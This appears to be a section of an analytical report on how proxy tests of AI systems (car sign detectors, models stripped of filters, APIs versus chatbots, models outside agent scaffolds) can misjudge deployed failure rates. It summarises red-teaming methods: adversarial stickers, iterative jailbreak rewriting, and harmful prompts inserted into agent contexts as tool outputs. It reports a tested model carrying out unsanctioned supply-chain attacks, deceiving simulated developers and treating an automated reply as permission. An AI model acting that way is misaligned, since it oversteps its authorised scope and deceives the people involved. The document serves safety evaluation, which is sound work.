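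The researchers fitted each method to two open detectors, which gave six stickers for each type of sign. Two of the cars read stop signs and three read speed-limit signs, so there were 30 combinations of car, sign and sticker. They ran each combination three times on the roof of a car park. Without stickers, the cars read every sign correctly.

| Car and sign | Keeps a detected sign in memory | Stickers that hid the sign |
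|---|---|---|
| C1, stop | No | 0 of 6 |
| C2, stop | Yes | 2 of 6 |
| C2, speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| C3, speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| C4, speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |

Two of the 30 combinations (6.67 per cent) worked, each in all three runs. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6 per cent when the stickers moved from one research model to another. If the 30 combinations were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval would be about 1 to 22 per cent, still well below the published average.

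The published rates also did not predict which method would work. The method with the highest rate, 89.8 per cent, failed on every car, while the one with the lowest, 18.9 per cent, produced one of the two successes. One original team had reported success against a commercial car, but Wang and colleagues could not repeat it on any of their four cars.

Memory may be part of the explanation. The team showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars kept treating the sign as present until they had passed it. To hide a sign from such a car, a sticker has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign.

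Suppose that the approach has $m$ stretches, each long enough for the car to detect and remember a sign, and that an attack works in each stretch independently with probability $x$. The chance of hiding a real sign throughout, and the chance of making a false sign appear at least once, are

$$P_{\text{hide}} = x^m, \qquad P_{\text{appear}} = 1 - (1-x)^m.$$

With $x$ at 50 per cent and five stretches, an attack would hide a sign only 3 per cent of the time but create a false one 97 per cent of the time. A conventional test that averages over camera frames would score both at 50 per cent.

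When Wang and colleagues applied a version of this formula to six research detectors, the average success rate of the three hiding methods fell from 39.1 to 12.6 per cent, much closer to the result on real cars. But memory cannot be the whole explanation, because C1 had no such memory and resisted all six stickers, while both successes were on a car that had it. The formula also assumes that stretches are independent. In practice, a sticker that fools a detector at 20 metres will often fool it at 18, so hiding a sign is easier than the formula predicts.

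The tests were also unusually hard for the attacker. The cars drove at 5 miles an hour and started more than about 50 metres from the sign, the distance at which they could read a normal one. At that speed, a car takes more than 20 seconds to cover 50 metres, compared with less than four seconds at 30 miles an hour. A faster car would have fewer chances to detect the sign, so the 6.67 per cent may understate how often these stickers would work on a road.

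Memory makes it harder to hide a sign from a detector but easier to make the detector register a false one. One of the three methods has a version that creates false signs. Averaged over frames on the six research detectors, this version looked less effective than the hiding version, but after the team allowed for memory, its estimated success rate was 64.2 per cent, compared with 12.4 per cent for hiding. The team did not try false signs on the commercial cars, so the 64.2 per cent is only an estimate. Still, a tester who used a detector without memory as the proxy would probably overestimate the risk from hidden signs and underestimate the risk from false ones.

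## Models tested without their system prompts and filters

In the sticker tests, the commercial cars kept detected signs in memory, but the open detectors used as substitutes did not. Testers of language models create a similar difference on purpose when they run a deployed model without the product's system prompt and filters. The model's weights are the same with or without them, so a weakness in the weights is present in both cases. But the system prompt and filters may stop a failure before it reaches anyone, and they may cause failures of their own.

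OpenAI describes three layers of protection against cyber abuse: refusals that it trains into the model, classifiers that run around the model, and offline detection, which finds and disrupts abuse separately from the live conversation. A model tested without the classifiers can still refuse, so its failure rate measures how often it fails to refuse.

### What the filter leaves over

If the added layers do nothing but block, a harmful answer reaches the user only when the model produces it and the filter misses it:

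$$P(\text{harm reaches user}) = P(\text{model fails}) \times P(\text{filter misses} \mid \text{model fails}).$$

If a model tested without its system prompt and filters complies with 10 per cent of a set of harmful requests, and the product's filter catches 95 per cent of those failures, the product fails on 10% × 5% = 0.5 per cent of the requests, a twentieth of the rate found in the test.

The last term is hard to estimate. A developer may know what share of a general collection of harmful requests its filter catches, but the model refuses most of those anyway. The filter matters only for requests that get past the model, and many of those are disguised. A disguise that gets a request past the model may well get it past the filter too, especially if the filter is a smaller language model with similar training. If the filter catches only 60% of the requests that get past the model, the product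 fails on 10% × 40% = 4%, eight times as many.

The same filter can have both catch rates, as this example of 1,000 harmful requests shows.

| | Filter catches | Filter misses |
|---|---|---|
| Model complies | 60 | 40 |
| Model refuses | 890 | 10 |

The filter catches 950 of the 1,000 requests, or 95 per cent, but only 60 of the 100 on which the model fails. Someone who knows only that the model fails on 10 per cent of requests and the filter on 5 per cent can conclude only that the product fails on between 0 and 5 per cent. The rate is 0 if the filter catches every request on which the model fails, and 5 per cent if the model complies with every request that the filter misses.

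A developer can easily measure what share of the stripped model's failures the filter catches by running the filter on the requests and answers where the model failed. If it catches 60 out of 100, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the catch rate is about 50 to 70 per cent, which rules out a rate as high as 95 per cent. Outsiders who can't run the filter separately have to send the failing requests to the product.

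Replaying old failures will probably make the filter look stronger than it is, though. The testers who found those failures were attacking the stripped model and never tried to get past the filter, whereas an attacker on the real product has to get past both and will adapt. AISI's specialists got past GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards by attacking them directly, and replaying failures from a stripped model could not have settled whether that was possible.

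The filter's catch rate also affects how much warning the developer gets. When an attacker's requests get past the model, a filter that catches 95 per cent of them blocks 19 for every one it lets through, while a filter that catches 60 per cent blocks only 1.5. The weaker filter therefore lets more harm out and gives the developer fewer blocked requests from which to spot the attacker's account.

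Harmful tasks that take many steps are easier to stop. If a task needs five requests and the filter independently catches 60 per cent of them, all five get through only about 1 per cent of the time. The same arithmetic made it hard for a sticker to hide a sign from a car with memory. In both cases the catches may not be independent, and here a disguise that works on one request is likely to work on the next.

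### Perfect scores that came from the filter

Testers can also attribute a filter's effect to the model. *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026) is a safety benchmark that sorts harmful requests into 335 categories based on government regulations and company policies. The study tested 14 models on 2,680 prompts, two per category in each of four languages. One prompt in each pair opened with an appeal to authority. A language model scored the responses, giving 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for a partial or evasive answer and 0 for full compliance.

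GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 averaged a perfect 1.00 because moderation in their APIs blocked every prompt before the model processed it. The other 12 models ranged from 0.17 for Mistral Large to 0.89 for Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model.

The benchmark therefore does not measure how often GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.8 would comply if a prompt got through the filter. Opus may be safer or more dangerous than Haiku. The difference between 1.00 and 0.89 compares a filter with a model, so it does not show how two models differ.

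For customers who use the same API, the perfect scores are better evidence. The prompts include translations of the same requests, so they are hardly independent tests. If each category amounts to one test, a run with no misses puts the filter's miss rate below about 0.9 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, compared with about 0.1 per cent if all 2,680 prompts were independent. Apart from the appeal to authority, the prompts also included little designed to get around the filter.

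It is a little odd that moderation blocked every prompt, since some ask for advice in heavily regulated industries or for automated decisions, and many other models scored below 0.10 on those because they nearly always complied. A filter strict enough to stop all such prompts in four languages probably stops some harmless ones too, but the benchmark has no harmless prompts to test this. Alternatively, the providers may have reacted to the account. OpenAI applies stricter refusals to GPT-6 Astra users it flags as potentially high risk, and an account that sends thousands of harmful prompts would be an obvious candidate for similar treatment. The scores would look the same in either case, but if the account triggered the blocking, a new user might face a weaker filter.

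### Why testers switch the safeguards off

One reason to remove a filter before testing is that testers learn nothing about the model behind a filter that blocks everything. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the team turned the classifiers off for its September 2026 test for much the same reason, to measure what the model attempts when nothing intervenes.

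The model's only instruction was to complete a cybersecurity evaluation, in an environment simulated by other language models. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they depend on. According to Help Net Security, Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, both earlier OpenAI models. During the attacks, Astra deceived simulated software developers, for instance by inventing identities.

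AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack. Astra also often asked for permission, which the older models never did. It got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Clearer instructions seem to have reduced the behaviour without removing it, so a product's system prompt might help but could not be the only protection.

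The rate for the public product would be 29.2 per cent multiplied by the share of these attacks that OpenAI's classifiers miss, which AISI did not measure. The classifiers would have to stop 78 per cent of Astra's attacks to bring its rate down to Sol's 6.3 per cent, and about 97 per cent to bring it below 1 per cent. Both seem achievable, since an attack like this takes many steps and gives the classifiers several chances to stop it.

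Comparing the models is more useful. If AISI tested all three the same way, the tendency to attack grew from one release to the next, and effective classifiers would have hidden the change. A developer can respond to the increase by changing how it trains the next model.

AISI later tested, also without the safeguards, what models could do when told to attack a simulated company network. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke in on every completed run, although the network had no deliberately planted weakness, while GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in.

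When a stripped model always succeeds, the first factor in the filter formula is 1, and the product's failure rate equals the rate at which its safeguards miss. For Sol, the first factor appears close to zero in a limited number of runs, so protection on this task depends little on the safeguards. A stripped test can therefore identify the tasks that need very good filters, but it can't show whether the filters are that good.

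Some people also use a model with fewer safeguards than the public has. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, a Turkish news report, OpenAI requires additional vetting for wider access to the model that AISI tested. For a customer who passes, a test without the system prompt and filters may be a closer proxy than a test of the ordinary chatbot. For the evaluators, the tested system can itself be the one in use. In AISI's July 2026 incident, agents acted against real people, so this was a real failure of the system AISI was running, whatever it implied about the public product.

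Theft of a model's weights is the extreme case, because the thief would run the model on other computers without the developer's filters or monitoring, and the second factor in the formula would be 1. *AIR-BENCH Live* lists weight theft among the risks it added based on recent regulation. A thief could train the model to stop refusing, so even a test without the system prompt and filters understates this danger unless the testers also try to overcome the refusals.

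A failure rate measured without system prompts and filters still can't be treated as the deployed product's rate. TRT Haber reports that OpenAI responded to the network test by saying that AISI had examined a pre-release version and that the released model has stricter safeguards. If so, the tested model differed from the released one in its checkpoint as well as its filters. But a developer's statement that its safeguards reduce the risk does not show by how much.

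Britain's National Cyber Security Centre noted that the models in the same test lacked the public versions' protections, but still urged organisations to reassess their defences at once because risk analyses from 2025 or earlier were probably out of date. That advice is reasonable, since it depends only on such attacks now being possible. Estimating how often ordinary customers could carry them out would require the missing filter rate.

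### The same questions through an API and a chatbot

If a test removed only the filters, the failure rate it measured would be an upper limit on the product's rate for the same inputs. The limit may not hold when system prompts, search and other product features are also missing, because these can raise or lower the failure rate. Researchers have tested this by sending identical prompts to a model's API and to the matching chatbot. The API usually lacks the chatbot's system prompt and product features, but it may have its own moderation.

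In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) compared seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on nine benchmarks of general ability, social bias, factual reliability and sycophancy (siding with the user regardless of merit). They asked every question five times through the API and five times through the chatbot interface, always in a new chat. They turned off memory and personalisation, disabled tools where the product allowed it, and submitted matching requests within seconds of each other to make an update between them unlikely.

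All seven systems were less accurate as chatbots than through their APIs, by 1.9 to 4.6 percentage points and by 3.4 on average. The largest gap, for GPT-5.4 Thinking, was about as large as the difference between two successive GPT versions tested through the API. The chatbots were also slightly less consistent, with two runs of the same question agreeing 94.8 per cent of the time, compared with 96.9 per cent for the APIs.

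Some tests showed much larger differences than the average. The sycophancy benchmark describes a personal dispute to the model twice, with the moral positions reversed the second time, and counts how often the model takes the writer's side both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points worse on this benchmark as a chatbot than through the API, so testing only the API would have badly underestimated how often the chatbot sides with its users.

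Some gaps ran the other way, so they partly cancel out in the average. The team obtained publicly circulated system prompts for five of the seven systems. For those five, the average gap, ignoring direction, was 6.5 points.

Wang and colleagues then tried to make the API behave like the chatbot. Adding the circulated system prompts barely reduced the gap, from 6.5 points to 6.4. But it lowered the API's consistency to 95.4 per cent, close to the chatbot's, so system prompts may explain why chatbots vary more, though not why they make more errors. However, the circulated prompts may be incomplete or out of date. In tests of four models on two benchmarks, settings that control how randomly a model picks its words made no significant difference, and the amount of reasoning mattered in only one comparison.

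An outsider therefore can't reliably rebuild the chatbot from its API by adjusting the available settings. The cause of the gap is unknown. Wang and colleagues matched the chatbot and the API by model name but could not verify that both ran the same checkpoint, so some of the gap may come from different weights rather than from the layers around the model.

In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) studied one model, GPT-5.3 Instant, in more detail. They sent 401 questions to ChatGPT and the API, with and without web search, three times each. The questions came from BBQ, which tests whether a model falls back on social stereotypes, and SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about safety. The table shows some of their results alongside some from Wang and colleagues, including results on a third benchmark, WinoGrande, which tests everyday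 reasoning.

| System and benchmark | Audit | API accuracy | Chatbot accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Thinking, BBQ | Wang and colleagues | 92.8% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant, BBQ | Wang and colleagues | 91.5% | 93.9% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant, BBQ, no search | Encarnación and colleagues | 81.9% | 79.1% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant, SafetyBench, no search | Encarnación and colleagues | 88.5% | 85.9% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant, SafetyBench, with search | Encarnación and colleagues | 80.6% | 84.4% |
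| Claude Sonnet 4.6, WinoGrande | Wang and colleagues | 92.4% | 88.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, WinoGrande | Wang and colleagues | 87.3% | 89.0% |

These rows are not a fair sample, because several come from the papers' own examples of reversals. They show that API scores can be too high or too low as estimates of chatbot scores, and that the better model by API can be the worse one as a chatbot. Across the nine benchmarks, the ranking of the seven systems by API had an average correlation of only 0.52 with their ranking as chatbots. Agreement was worst where the systems had nearly equal scores, as expected, since a difference of a point or two is then enough to change their order.

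The two audits disagree about GPT-5.3 Instant on BBQ. Both compared the chatbot with the same API model, but one found the chatbot better by 2.4 points and the other found it worse by 2.8. Wang and colleagues used paid enterprise accounts and Encarnación and colleagues used ChatGPT without logging in, and OpenAI may serve these users differently. The teams also drew different sets of only about 200 questions, so the gaps amount to five or six questions, and the BBQ result from Encarnación and colleagues narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. It is still uncertain whether the chatbot does better or worse than the API model on BBQ.

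Encarnación and colleagues also checked how much of the difference was due to chance by comparing repeated runs through the same route. On BBQ without search, two API runs gave different answers to the same question 8.9 per cent of the time, and two chatbot runs did so 10 per cent of the time. An API run and a chatbot run disagreed 13 per cent of the time. The route makes a difference, but most of the disagreement would exist without it. A tester who ran each question only once through each route would attribute all 13 per cent to the route.

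The model refused to answer only six times, on four BBQ questions, which is too few refusals to compare. Three of those questions drew a refusal in only one of three runs. Encarnación and colleagues argue that a safeguard is useless if it fails when someone resubmits a question. That may be true of dangerous requests, but these questions were about stereotypes and had an acceptable answer among the options, so the refusals may have been mistakes.

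Multiple-choice questions are also very different from the conversations in which a chatbot might harm someone. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested how ChatGPT responds to users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. They used 14 opening scenarios, with a language model playing the user for 20 turns, and ran each scenario on ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, both through the API and in the chatbot. Research assistants graded every reply for harmful behaviour, such as treating a delusion as true, and for helpful behaviour, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help.

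ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the chatbot, and the chatbot suggested outside help 40 times as often. ChatGPT-5 behaved worse in the chatbot than through the API, though the gap was smaller. In the chatbot, ChatGPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behaviour as ChatGPT-5. By these figures, it showed around six times as much through the API, so API tests would have exaggerated how much the newer model improved on the older one.

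OpenAI documents both API models as ways to evaluate the models behind the chatbot, so a tester had good reason to trust them. But each combination of model and route had only 14 conversations. The two graders agreed only moderately, although an automated judge produced the same main results. When Kirgis and colleagues tested the same API model two months apart, its behaviour reversed completely, so some of the difference between the API and the chatbot could come from a change in the model behind one of them.

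### Failures that only the added layers produce

ChatGPT-5 behaved worse as a chatbot than through the API, possibly because something in the product spoiled answers that the model would otherwise have got right. The filter formula doesn't account for this, but the general formula for a target's failure rate does, through $m$, the share of proxy passes that fail on the target. Here, $m$ is the share of good answers that the added layers turn into failures. If the stripped model fails 10 per cent of the time and the filter catches 95 per cent of those failures, the product fails 0.5 per cent of the time when $m$ is zero. If the added layers also spoil one good answer in 200, the product fails 0.95 per cent of the time, and a test of the stripped model would miss nearly half of those failures, however carefully the tester measured the filter.

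Web search is one such layer. In the audit by Encarnación and colleagues, switching on search lowered GPT-5.3 Instant's accuracy on SafetyBench by 7.9 points through the API and 1.5 points in the chatbot. Search also introduced a new kind of failure, pointing the user to a bad source. The API is a poor proxy for testing this, because for a typical question only about 4 per cent of the web pages cited by the API or the chatbot were cited by both.

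Faults in the instructions can do more damage. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages on X. In its apology, xAI blamed an update to code upstream of the bot, which it said was independent of the underlying language model. For 16 hours, outdated code had made Grok susceptible to the content of users' posts, including extremist ones. Testing the model without that code would have missed the trigger, as would testing the whole product a day before the update. But the model still contributed, since one that resisted such instructions more firmly would have done less harm. Testers could look for that weakness in advance by giving a stripped model deliberately bad system prompts.

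Bugs in serving software can make a model's answers worse even when its weights and prompt stay the same. Anthropic's September 2025 report, *A postmortem of three recent issues*, traced weeks of complaints about Claude to three infrastructure bugs. One sent some requests to servers set up for a different configuration, affecting 0.8 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first and 16 per cent in the worst hour. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Anthropic acknowledged that its evaluations had not detected the decline users were reporting.

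If 0.8 per cent of requests went to a wrong server, a tester who sent 100 independent requests would have had a 45 per cent chance of never reaching one. Anthropic's requests were not independent, because a conversation that began on a wrong server tended to stay there. Some users therefore had poor service for a long time while most noticed nothing, and an average over all requests would have hidden this.

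An open-weight model can also differ from the version that was tested when other companies host it. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared answers from 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models with answers from the weights that Meta had published. Answers from 11 of the 31 endpoints were statistically distinguishable from those of the published weights. A host might, for example, compress the weights to save money or set them up differently. The comparison did not measure safety, and different answers are not necessarily worse. But if a tester finds no failures in the downloaded weights, that result may not hold for customers of those 11 endpoints, who may be using a different version under the same name.

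## Models tested outside their agent scaffolds

In an agent, a model's answer can trigger an action whose result goes back to the model. A test of the model on its own ends with the answer, so it leaves out both the action and the feedback.

Engineers similarly separate a steering network from the car when they test it offline. They show it recorded images and compare its steering with the correct angles. In online testing, the network controls a car, usually a simulated one, in a closed loop.

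### Small steering errors that add up

Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, compared the two modes on three publicly available steering networks, using a commercial simulator called PreScan. They generated 90 scenarios that together covered the possible pairs of settings, such as weather and road type. For the offline test, the simulator recorded $n$ images from a car that followed the road, with the correct steering angle $\theta_i$ for each. If the network answers $\hat\theta_i$, its average error is

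$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|\theta_i - \hat\theta_i|.$$

A network failed offline if its average error was 2.5 degrees or more, and online if the car strayed about a metre or more from the centre of its lane. The team chose the 2.5-degree limit to match the one-metre limit. At 30 kilometres an hour, a car travels 22.5 metres in 2.7 seconds, the reaction time that the team assumed. A car that heads 2.5 degrees off course for that distance ends up about one metre to the side (22.5 × sin 2.5°).

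| Network | Failed online | Missed offline | False alarms offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 76 of 90 | 40 | 1 |
| Chauffeur | 72 of 90 | 57 | 0 |
| Komanda | 76 of 90 | 53 | 1 |

Across the three networks, 74 of the 76 offline failures recurred online, a transfer rate of 97 per cent and a likelihood ratio of about 7.6. An offline pass only slightly lowered the chance of an online failure. Of the 194 tests passed offline, 150 (77 per cent) failed online, compared with 83 per cent of all tests. Offline tests alone would have missed two thirds of the online failures.

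In one of the missed failures, the network's error was less than 1 degree on every image, yet the car drifted more than 1.5 metres from the centre of its lane. The average error ignores direction, so a network that errs alternately left and right gets the same score as one that always errs left, although only the second drifts steadily out of its lane. At 30 kilometres an hour, a constant heading error of 1 degree moves a car a metre sideways in about seven seconds. The offline images also come from a car that is correctly positioned in its lane, so testing on them doesn't check whether the network can steer back after drifting.

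Feedback can also cancel errors, as it did for the small model car, so an offline failure could be harmless online. That rarely happened here, probably because each network did all the steering, with no separate planner or controller to correct it. Even the two false alarms were borderline, and the team found that the cars stayed within the limit only because the roads were short.

The share of online failures that offline testing misses also depends on the scenarios. *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2019) had earlier tested two of the networks in 50 random scenarios with the same limits. Offline testing missed 17 of Chauffeur's 41 online failures (41 per cent), compared with 79 per cent in the later study. For Autumn the share hardly changed, from 48 to 53 per cent.

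The team then searched for conditions under which testers could trust the offline result. After more than 700 scenarios and about 350 hours of simulation, the best rule for predicting agreement between the two modes was right only 71 per cent of the time. The rules also differed by network. On curved roads, the two modes disagreed about Autumn 95 per cent of the time but agreed about Chauffeur slightly more than half the time.

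Ul Haq and colleagues conclude that offline results can't reduce the effort of online testing. That seems a little too strong. A tester could skip the online runs for scenarios that had already failed offline, which would have saved 76 of the 270 runs here. When testing Autumn, they could also start with curved roads. Every run took place in a simulator, so the online results are also only a proxy for driving on real roads.

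### Successful prompts in recorded agent contexts

A language-model agent has a similar loop, so a pass by the stand-alone model may be just as unreliable. Wicaksono, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap: Comparing Model- vs Agentic-Level Red Teaming*, tested this on gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model with about 20 billion parameters. They drew 50 harmful objectives at random from a public collection and kept the 38 that the model refused when asked directly. GPT-4o-mini rewrote each request up to four times in response to the model's answers and scored those answers for harmfulness. Only the highest score counted as a success. The attack succeeded on 15 of the 38 objectives (39 per cent).

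The team then built a sales analysis assistant for an online shop, with six agents that hand work to one another. Four user queries led to 29 model calls, and the team recorded the model's context for each. They added the 15 successful prompts to the end of these contexts in three ways.

| The added prompt appears as | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| A message from the user | 57% |
| A message from the model itself | 42% |
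| The output of a tool | 40% |

These figures lack the baseline needed to read them as transfer rates. Each of the 15 prompts had to succeed only once on the stand-alone model to be included, and the paper doesn't report how often they would succeed there again. The team did run such a check inside the agent, where prompts that had succeeded in a context lost 50 to 80 per cent of their effectiveness when reinserted into the same context. If the original 15 were equally unstable, they would have worked on the stand-alone model only 20 to 50 per cent of the time, and a user message inside the agent would have been more dangerous than the same message outside it.

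Wicaksono and colleagues make the stronger claim that some failures, which they call "agentic-only", exist only in the agent. They chose 15 of the 23 objectives that had failed on the stand-alone model and tried them again in the recorded contexts, this time letting the rewriting model see each context. On average, 46 per cent succeeded in contexts that ended with a tool call and 37 per cent in the others.

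The agent setting allowed far more attempts, however. Each objective got up to four tries on the stand-alone model and up to five in each of 29 contexts, or 145 in all. If each try had a 2 per cent chance of success in either setting, all four tries on the stand-alone model would fail 92 per cent of the time, but at least one of the 145 would succeed 95 per cent of the time. An objective could therefore seem to succeed only in the agent setting even if the context made no difference.

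The averages for single contexts are a fairer comparison, with five tries against four. But a model that withstands four tries once may give way in the next round. If every try on every objective had the same independent chance $p$ of success, the first result would imply

$$1-(1-p)^4 = \frac{15}{38}, \qquad p \approx 0.12.$$

Five fresh tries would then succeed about 47 per cent of the time, almost the same rate as in the tool-calling contexts and higher than in the others, so a second round on the stand-alone model might have done as well. This estimate is probably too high, because objectives not achieved in the first round are likely to be harder than average, so some of the agent effect may be real. Finding out would require giving the 15 objectives the same number of new tries on the stand-alone model and sending it the prompts that had worked in the agent. The paper reports neither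 test.

The agent wasn't running during the attacks, either. The model received recorded messages with a prompt added at the end, and the judge scored its reply. The experiment therefore shows how an agent's messages change the model's next answer, but not what the agent would have done afterwards.

Comparisons between contexts are sounder, because every context got the same prompts and the same number of tries. The success rate of the 15 original prompts ranged from 13 per cent in one context to 87 per cent in another, although with so few prompts part of that range is chance. Neither the length of the context nor the type of tool explained the differences. The paper warns that handing work to another agent is the riskiest operation. Two such hand-overs had success rates of 60 and 67 per cent, but another had 27 per cent, the lowest rate the paper lists.

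### Scaffolds that barely change the score

A much larger experiment, *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), had more reassuring results. It put the same questions to the February 2026 versions of six models, with and without three scaffolds. The questions came from four benchmarks covering social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and whether a model refuses the right requests. After exclusions, 60,112 answers remained.

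The first scaffold, a ReAct loop, lets the model write down its reasoning, call a tool and read the result before it answers. In the second, a copy of the model criticises the model's initial answer, and the model may revise it once. In the third, map-reduce, the model splits a question into parts, answers each part and combines the answers. The table gives the share of answers scored as safe on the benchmarks, and the change in percentage points under each scaffold.

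| Model | Stand-alone | ReAct loop | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |
| All six | 75.9% | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

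Before collecting the data, Gringras decided to treat a change of less than 2 points as no change. By that standard, the loop and the critic made no difference on average, but map-reduce clearly did. Gemini's row leaves out the sycophancy benchmark, on which the other models scored worst, so its high baseline isn't comparable with theirs.

Much of the map-reduce drop came from how the scaffold passed on the questions. Three of the benchmarks are multiple-choice, and when the model split a question into parts, the answer options usually got lost. Gringras restored the options for 200 questions on five models. This recovered 40 to 91 per cent of the drop for four of the models and none of it for Llama 4. An agent that works this way would lose the same information, so the drop matters to its users, but it doesn't mean the model itself has become more biased or less truthful.

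Averages also hid large changes in opposite directions. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, while the average over all models rose by only 0.4. The critic had opposite effects within a single benchmark. On bias questions where the text gives the answer, accuracy with the critic fell from 84.9 to 67.9 per cent, but on those where the right answer is that nobody can tell, it rose from 96.8 to 98.6 per cent. The critic seems to have pushed models towards declining to answer, which counts as wrong on the first kind of question and safe on the second.

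The result for the ReAct loop may be weak evidence about agents, because the models rarely used the loop. They had a calculator, a text search and a scratchpad, but only 3,517 of 14,441 logged runs, about a quarter, contain a tool call. Without a tool call, the loop ends after one answer, so in the other runs the scaffold only added some instructions.

Gringras also used Opus 4.6 as the main model for building the test software, and acknowledges that this could have favoured Opus in ways that are hard to detect. Excluding Opus reduces the map-reduce loss from 7.3 points to 5.6, so the main finding doesn't depend on that model.

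### Requests refused in chat and carried out with a tool

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) measured whether a model that refuses a request in chat also declines to carry it out. Its 2,304 prompts covered finance, healthcare, education and law, and half were harmful. Each group of three prompts had the same intent, but one was a plain chat request, one gave the model tools, and one gave it tools and pressed it to comply. The tools included ones for sending a wire transfer, retrieving a patient's record and changing a student's grade. The models wrote the tool calls, but nothing executed them. Fixed rules flagged unsafe calls, such as those that asked for protected data or left out a required approval.

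The main measure is the share of requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe call when the model had tools. This is $m$, with the chat test as the proxy. The published totals are also enough to calculate $t$, the rate of unsafe calls on requests the model complied with in chat. The table shows both for the prompts without added pressure.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call when refused in chat ($m$) | Unsafe call when not refused in chat ($t$) |
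|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

Chat refusals were weak evidence about tool calls. A failure to refuse in chat multiplies the odds of an unsafe call by 1.2 to 2.3, depending on the model, and a refusal multiplies them by 0.7 to 0.9. Knowing whether Qwen3-14B refused in chat changes the chance of an unsafe call by only 10 percentage points. Qwen3-14B also had the largest gap in the study, 66 per cent, under pressure to comply. Pressure raised Mistral's gap from 29 to 35 per cent but didn't raise the other models' gaps.

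A model may make few unsafe calls because it rarely uses its tools, not because it has good judgement. Command R called a tool on only 11 per cent of harmful requests, but every one of those calls broke a rule. It also used tools on only 40 per cent of harmless requests, compared with 83 per cent for Llama-3.1-70B. A version of Command R trained to use its tools more readily might well make more unsafe calls.

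Part of the gap may come from the prompts, because the tool prompts name specific tools and the chat prompts never mention any. The wording therefore changed along with the model's abilities, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two effects. Each request got only one run per setting, and a model that refuses once in chat may not refuse the next time. The rules also treat very different calls alike. For example, they count a transfer request with an empty approval field as unsafe, though a well-built payment system would reject it.

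The size of the gap depended heavily on the system prompt. Compared with a neutral prompt, explicit safety reminders reduced the gap from 25 to 3 per cent for Gemma, from 37 to 11 per cent for Llama and from 63 to 39 per cent for Qwen. Instructions that encouraged tool use roughly doubled it for Mistral and Command R. A developer who tests with one system prompt and deploys with another could therefore badly misjudge how often an agent makes unsafe calls.

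### Showing a model a tool

In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) kept a set of harmful requests fixed and changed the instructions around them one thing at a time, to separate the effect of the wording from that of the tools. They took the requests from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents, and tested eight open-weight models. The first setting was an ordinary chat. The second added a system prompt suited to an agent but no tools. The third listed the tools the harmful task would need and told the model to answer in ordinary prose. The last told the model to act. The table gives refusal rates for four of the models.

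| Model | Chat | Agent instructions | Tools visible, prose answer requested | Told to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 87.1% | 78.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 98.1% | 88.9% | 79.4% |

The agent instructions alone had little effect. Making the tools visible lowered refusal in all eight models, by 6 to 39 points, even though the models had instructions not to use them. The drop was larger when the system prompt still encouraged tool calls. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-12B look equally safe in chat, but when told to act, Llama refuses about one harmful request in ten and Gemma refuses almost four in five.

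These results are stronger evidence than the experiment on recorded contexts that some failures appear only in an agent. The same model, gpt-oss-20b, refused nearly every request in chat but complied with about a fifth when told to act. No program rewrote the prompts, and the number of tries was the same in both settings.

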